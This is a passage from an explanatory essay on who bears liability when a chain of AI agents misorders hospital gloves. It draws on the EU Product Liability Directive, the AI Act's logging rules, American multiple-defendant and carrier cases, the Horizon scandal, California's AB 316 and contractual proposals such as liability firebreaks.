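A true explanation can also be used to evade responsibility. Nissenbaum observed that software companies treated "bugs" as unavoidable, like bad weather, and Cooper and colleagues think that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. A developer that expects a medical system to be right 94% of the time can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as an expected error. The procurement company could say that language models sometimes guess. That may well be what happened, but if the company knew B might guess, it had more reason to check large orders.

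### Blaming whoever is visible

Attribution can also put blame on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, often despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Suppose an employee of the procurement company has ten seconds to approve each of B's orders. The screen shows "gloves, case, 12" but not the hospital's original message. The employee clicks "approve" and becomes the only person named in the company's record of the order. The managers who set the time limit and designed the screen don't appear in it. A better signature on the approval would make the case against the employee look stronger, but it wouldn't make the case fairer.

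An article on AIhub argues that Elish's idea misses how such people also quietly correct mistakes before they cause harm, while the AI system gets the credit for being reliable. If the employee had corrected 20 of B's earlier orders before they went out, the messages to C would show 20 correct orders. Someone who read only those messages might conclude that B was dependable and the employee careless, when B's drafts would show the opposite.

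Companies can end up in the same position. The hospital deals with the procurement company and may never have heard of D or of the developer of B's model, so the procurement company is the obvious one to blame. Blaming it can be reasonable for compensation, if the contract makes it responsible for whoever it uses and it can recover the money from D. But this would be a poor way to decide whose agent needs fixing.

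## Who bears the loss when the records cannot establish the cause?

A court has to decide who pays even if an investigator's report ends with "cause unknown". If the hospital sues over the surplus gloves and the judge can't tell what went wrong, one side will still bear the $540. Legal systems have rules for this situation, some of which help the party that can't see inside a system, while others help the party that runs it.

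### Burden of proof, presumption and strict liability

The party with the burden of proof must convince the court of a disputed fact, and loses on that fact if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In civil cases the burden usually falls on the claimant, so the hospital would have to prove its claim against the procurement company. English and American courts ask whether the claim is more likely true than not, and reruns of B might not be enough to show that.

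Under a presumption, a court treats one fact as established once a party has proved another. If a company proves that it posted a correctly addressed letter, for example, a court may presume that the letter arrived. Most presumptions are rebuttable, which means the other side can still prove that the presumed fact is false, for instance by showing that the letter got lost.

Strict liability makes a party pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took all reasonable care. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but normally still has to prove what caused the harm. A hospital that couldn't tell whether B or D wrote "cases" would have the same difficulty under strict liability, unless a presumption helped.

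### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, combines strict liability with presumptions. Manufacturers must compensate people for damage their defective products cause. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public has a right to expect or as the law requires. Software counts as a product, and The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services and AI systems.

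Suppose the hospital's usual gloves are latex-free, but B orders latex ones, and a patient with a latex allergy has a severe reaction. If the procurement company developed B, the patient could sue the company as the manufacturer of a defective product. She would have to prove that B was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Her own evidence might be only her medical records and a box of the gloves.

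Under Article 9, if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. The company can request evidence from her on similar terms. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, in the Council of the European Union's final text, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling what it already holds. For example, the company could have to compile thousands of log entries into a document the patient's lawyer can read.

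Article 10 then contains five presumptions:

| What triggers it | What the court presumes | A possible case involving B |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective | The procurement company withholds B's logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | The law required B to keep logs for safety reasons, and B had no means of doing so |
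| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | The product was defective | A asked for "latex-free" gloves and B ordered latex |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | B is known to ignore allergy requirements, and an allergic reaction followed |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both | Nobody can tell from the logs why B chose latex, but a fault in B is likely |

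The defendant can rebut all five. The directive doesn't prescribe how, but the procurement company might show that B followed a clear request correctly, or that the patient was reacting to a medicine, not the gloves.

The fifth presumption is the most relevant to opaque agents. The recitals list machine learning among the technologies that can make proof excessively difficult. They add that a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, or how its characteristics make the causal link harder to prove. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the directive doesn't define "likely". This presumption should help most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, and may change little where "more likely than not" is already enough.

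Under the directive, if the model inside B was defective, its supplier and the procurement company could be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could claim the full amount from either. The procurement company is also liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed. If D counted as a component of B, the patient could claim from the procurement company without learning that D existed.

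The procurement company also couldn't pay her less by arguing that the hospital's request was vague. Under Article 13, another party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person, though her own fault can. The companies would still argue over whether the instructions or their execution caused the harm, but this wouldn't delay her compensation. The model supplier could raise the same issue in its defence, because a component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received.

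A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software within its control, including silent updates.

### Why the glove order falls outside the directive

The original glove order would fail at several points. Only natural persons can claim, and the hospital is an organisation. The damage must also be of a kind listed in Article 6:

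- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, but not to the defective product itself or to property used only for professional purposes
- loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The surplus gloves caused no injury or physical damage, so the hospital's lost money is a pure economic loss. Under the directive's recitals, such a loss alone doesn't create liability. The directive also concerns safety, not fitness for use, and the gloves in the 108 extra boxes are sound and safe.

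The hospital would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law, without the directive's presumptions. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for pure economic loss in negligence cases, so the contract is probably its best option. But the hospital has a contract only with the procurement company, so it could not bring a contract claim against C, D or the supplier of B's model.

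### From the directive to national law

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive continued to cover only products released before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product released on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

An agent released in 2025 will mostly remain under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software. Substantially modifying it can bring it under the new rules, and the recitals make clear that a software update can count as a substantial modification. The two sets of rules will operate side by side for about ten years, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

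EU countries also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished, publishing its law on 27 October.

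If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The patient would depend on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

National versions of the directive also differ, although countries generally may not make the rules stricter or looser. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties", which could make the fifth presumption easier to trigger. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

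Article 9 covers evidence held by the claimant or the defendant, and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. This gap matters for delegation chains, and Germany's law addresses it. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes how German courts can now also order suppliers and software providers outside the case to disclose evidence. If the patient in the latex example learned about D, a German court could order D's operator to produce its logs.

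D's operator could still refuse to reveal its trade secrets. The court can penalise a third party for an unjustified refusal, but it can't presume a defect because of it. German courts can also appoint an expert to assess whether evidence such as source code or training data needs to stay confidential, and only the other parties' lawyers can see the evidence during the assessment. Investigators had similar independent access to OpenAI's transcripts, but that access depended on the company's goodwill.

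In the UK, the Law Commission is proposing to treat software and AI systems as products. Its consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. The Legal 500 expects a final report in late 2027, so no new law is likely soon.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the AI Act's logs

The EU once planned a second law that might have helped the hospital. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced an AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach influenced the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

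Companies could have used this presumption too, for any kind of loss that national law compensates. It wouldn't have applied to contract claims, but it might have helped the hospital sue the supplier of B's model. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is about creating evidence. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. These duties were to start in August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as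 medical devices. The change took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Once the Act's logging duties apply, a court will be able to presume under the Product Liability Directive that a system without the required logging was defective. But an agent that orders gloves is not on the list of high-risk uses, though one that decides which emergency patients to treat first is. The Act also describes the purposes of the logs in general terms. For most systems it doesn't specify items such as the system prompt or the exact model version, so a company might comply and still be unable to explain an order.

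### When one of several people must have done it

Suppose the evidence gives a 45% chance that B caused a loss, 30% that C did, and 25% that D did. One of them is certainly responsible, but under the usual rule the hospital would lose against all three, because none of the figures is above 50%. American courts have faced this problem in cases about surgery and hunting.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient had his appendix removed and woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, and the muscles around it later wasted away. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him. The Supreme Court of California decided that everyone who had controlled his body, or the equipment that might have hurt him, could be called on to explain what they had done.

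The hope was that someone would explain what had happened. But at the new trial, all the defendants except the hospital's owner testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge found all of them liable, and an appeal court agreed. Critics object that a nurse who really had seen nothing had no way to clear herself.

The hospital's position in the glove dispute is a little like the unconscious patient's, since the events took place where it couldn't see them. But the *Ybarra* rule can produce an explanation only if someone has one. If B's operator never stored B's reasoning or memory, the operator couldn't explain "12 cases". American courts have also rarely applied the rule outside medicine, and three companies that exchange messages don't share a duty like the one an operating team owes its patient.

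*Summers v. Tice* (1948), also from California, has a narrower rule. Two hunters shot at a quail in the direction of their companion, and pellets hit him in the eye and the lip. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun had caused the injury. The court held that each hunter had to prove he hadn't caused it. Neither could, so each was liable for all the damage.

One of the two therefore had to pay for an injury he didn't cause, and the chance that each man had fired the harmful shot was no more than even. The usual defence of the rule is that both men had done something wrong, while the victim had not. To use the rule, the hospital would first have to prove that every suspect had been careless. It might show, for example, that the operators of B and D had both released their agents without testing them on orders that gave no unit, and that one of the two agents had written "cases".

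The rule also works poorly when some suspects are missing. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), daughters of women who had taken DES during pregnancy couldn't identify which manufacturer had made the drug their mothers took. As many as 200 companies might have made it, and most weren't in court. The Supreme Court of California refused to apply the hunters' rule and instead made each defendant liable in proportion to its share of the market. In a chain of agents, an undisclosed sub-agent could be missing in the same way, and market share would be a poor guide to which agent handled a particular order.

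*Anderson v. Somberg* (1975) is the one of these cases whose facts most resemble a chain of companies. During a back operation in New Jersey, the tip of a surgical instrument broke off in the patient's spine. The patient sued the surgeon, the hospital, the distributor and the manufacturer. The surgeon might have misused the instrument, the hospital might have supplied a worn one, or the instrument might have been faulty from the start. The jury cleared all four defendants.

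The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the patient was blameless and at least one defendant had to be liable, so each defendant had to prove that it wasn't responsible. If the defendants failed, the jury could not clear them all. The dissent objected that the culprit might not be in court, because the instrument was about four years old and other surgeons had used it.

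An agent and the model inside it raise much the same question as the surgeon and the instrument. The procurement company could blame the model, and the model's supplier could blame the system prompt. Under the *Anderson* rule, the two companies would have to show which of them was at fault. But the rule applies only if the claimant is blameless, and the procurement company would argue that the hospital may also be at fault because it wrote the vague request.

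### Claims along a chain of carriers

The Carmack Amendment, a US law from 1906, assigns liability for goods damaged in a chain of carriers. When several railways or trucking companies carry a shipment across state lines, the owner often can't tell which of them damaged it. The law lets the owner claim from the carrier that first received the goods or the one that delivered them, even if another carrier was at fault. A carrier that pays can recover the money from the one that had the goods when the damage occurred.

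The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1911, reasoning in part that carriers who do business together can find the one responsible far more easily than the shipper can.

The owner has to prove that the goods were in good condition at the start, that they arrived damaged or not at all, and the amount of the loss. To avoid paying, the carrier must prove that it wasn't negligent and that the damage came from one of a few accepted causes, such as a natural disaster, the nature of the goods, or an act of the shipper. In a 1964 case about spoiled melons, a jury found that the railway hadn't been negligent. The railway still had to pay because it hadn't proved that the melons' own nature caused the spoilage.

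The Carmack Amendment wouldn't cover the surplus gloves, since they arrived undamaged. But a similar rule for agents would suit the hospital well, because the hospital could claim from the procurement company, the only company it dealt with, without having to find D or obtain C's records. The procurement company would then have a reason to keep evidence against its own subcontractors.

Whether an instruction was "in good condition" when it left the hospital is harder to judge. Anyone can see whether a crate is wet, but "12 of the usual gloves" may be clear to one agent and ambiguous to another. The procurement company would probably argue that the vague wording was an act of the shipper. The parties would therefore still dispute the instruction, but the procurement company would have to prove its side, and unanswered questions would count against it.

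In return, carriers can agree with the shipper to limit their liability, usually for a lower price, and the law replaces most state-law claims. Companies that run agents would probably want a similar limit before accepting responsibility for every later hop.

### The Post Office and Horizon

A presumption can also favour the party that controls the evidence. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The presumption helped the Post Office win convictions against branch managers using figures from Horizon, its faulty accounting system.

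Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required evidence that a computer had been working properly before a court could rely on its records. The Law Commission considered this requirement unnecessary, and Parliament repealed it in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. That left courts with the older presumption that computers work properly unless there is evidence otherwise. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) links this presumption directly to the wrongful convictions of Post Office sub-postmasters.

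A sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which had built the system, held the records of known faults. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had seriously failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024.

Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that the scandal led to about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. By the end of September 2026, the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people, many of whom had lost money without being convicted. Former sub-postmasters with Horizon convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply for compensation.

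Reform has been slow. In January 2025, the government opened a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which has since closed. The first volume of the public inquiry's report came out that July. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, a later article in Solicitors Journal, describes the presumption as still in force and calls for urgent reform.

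Some proposals would go further than bringing back the old rule. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because the justice system now uses AI whose outputs are probabilistic. Proof that such a system was "working properly" would be weak evidence that a particular output was right. *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), from CILEX, a professional body for lawyers, expects that if the presumption were removed, courts and lawyers would soon settle on what proof of reliability to require, which would limit the extra work for prosecutors.

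A similar mistake is possible in a chain of agents. If the procurement company's log recorded the hospital's request as "12 cases", and a court presumed that the log was correct, the hospital would have to prove an error in a system it can't inspect. It might be able to do so with its own copy of the message, but the sub-postmasters had no such copy because Horizon kept the only full accounts.

### California's AB 316

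In California, a company that can't explain its agent's behaviour can't defend itself by blaming the agent. AB 316, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

The hospital would still have to prove its case, because the law doesn't create strict liability or shift the burden of proof. The company can still argue that its AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. In the glove dispute, the procurement company couldn't avoid liability by saying that B acted on its own, but it could blame A's wording or D's agent.

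### Agreeing on the loss in advance

Companies can also write their own liability rules. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains. A firebreak is a point, fixed in advance by contract, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority.

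A firebreak between B and D would require B to guarantee D's work or ask the hospital before passing the order on. The hospital would then know whom to claim from without having to find out what D did. The guarantee would have to come from the procurement company, and it would be worth only as much as that company could pay.

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to undo, such as trades or deleted databases. An order for gloves might need only a light one if the supplier accepts returns. They also worry about agents that carry out any request that breaks no clear rule, and so pass misunderstandings quickly down the chain. They want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to question. A firebreak doesn't ensure this by itself, because B could accept liability for D, guess the unit, and still leave the hospital and the procurement company arguing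 about the request.

*RAILS* is a more detailed proposal. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, start from the problem that an agent can have permission to buy, make a valid payment to an honest seller, and still harm its user by ordering the wrong thing. They propose a "clearing" stage to decide whether the agent did what it had promised before a payment becomes final:

1. The parties sign an Obligation Object, a machine-readable contract that states the task, the conditions for accepting the result, and the evidence required.
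2. The agent carries out the task, and its operator and outside sources collect the evidence in one package.
3. Several independent checkers, which can include software and people, assess the evidence.
4. The system combines their verdicts into a decision that covers performance, fault and the size of the loss.
5. It then instructs a payment or escrow service to release, refund or withhold money.

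The contract also sets a minimum quality of evidence for any decision with significant financial consequences. For example, a signed receipt from C might meet the minimum, while B's own account of its reasoning might not.

If each hop had its own contract, B would owe the hospital 12 boxes, and C would owe B whatever B had ordered. Each company would answer to the one that hired it, so the hospital could recover from the procurement company even if D had caused the mistake.

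Most of the benefit would come from the first step, because someone would have to fill in the unit before B ordered anything. But RAILS turns ordinary language into a signed contract, and software interpreting "12 of the usual gloves" might mistakenly write "12 cases" into the contract, which the hospital would then sign.

The minimum standard also doesn't settle who bears a loss when no evidence meets it. If a payment can't move, the money stays where it is, which favours the hospital if the money is still in escrow and the procurement company if the hospital has already paid. The contract would need a default rule, much like a legal burden of proof.

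### What the rules encourage companies to do

The main argument for shifting the burden of proof is that it makes records valuable to the company that can keep them. Suppose B handles 10,000 orders a year, and 10 of them end in an unexplained loss of $540 each. Full logs would show that B was at fault in four of these cases and not in the other six:

| | Without logs | With full logs |
|---|---|---|
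| Customers must prove B's fault | B's operator pays $0 | B's operator pays $2,160 |
| B's operator must prove that B wasn't at fault | B's operator pays $5,400 | B's operator pays $2,160 |

If the operator bears the burden of proof, full logs save it $3,240 a year, so they are worth keeping if they cost less than about 32 cents an order. Logs can only cost the operator money if customers bear the burden instead. Both results assume the operator hands over honest logs. An operator that bears the burden also has a stronger reason to forge a log that clears it of fault, so shifting the burden to the operator works better when the other side holds signed copies or hashes.

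Making operators pay can also encourage them to build safer agents. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) present an economic model of agents that act inside people's online accounts, in which the companies that provide the agents spend too little on safety when part of the harm falls on others. Zhang and Xu don't test this on real companies, but the same reasoning applies to an operator whose customers bear the losses from its agent's unexplained mistakes.

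Customers' incentives also matter. If the procurement company always paid, the hospital would have less reason to make A write "boxes". The Product Liability Directive and the Carmack Amendment both take some account of this by allowing a defence based on the claimant's own conduct.

Shifting the burden also makes some blameless companies pay. Even perfect logs may not show whether clearer wording would have changed a particular order, so B's operator could keep complete logs and still be unable to clear itself. A large operator can treat this as a running cost. In the example, it could cover the 10 losses by adding 54 cents to the price of each order.

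Now suppose a small vendor handles 100 orders a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of an unexplained $54,000 loss. Its average annual loss is the same $5,400, but it would lose nothing in about nine years out of ten, and a single loss could put it out of business. Insurance would solve this if the vendor could get it at a fair price. Insurers will probably prefer companies with many years of data on their failures, which favours large, established operators over new ones.

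Under the directive, a manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree with that company not to claim compensation back from it. An injured person can still sue either of them. The European Commission must also report on the availability of product liability insurance when it reviews the directive, first by December 2030.

What triggers the shift in the burden of proof also matters. A rule like the one in *Anderson* puts the burden on every company that handled the task, including C, which only filled the order it received. A presumption triggered by withheld evidence is fairer to C, because C can avoid it by handing over B's order for 12 cases. But it doesn't work against a company that keeps no logs, because that company has no evidence to withhold. To close that gap, a law or a contract has to specify which records a company must keep. The AI Act's logging rules don't do this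 for agents that place ordinary business orders, so the hospital would have to put the requirement in its contract.
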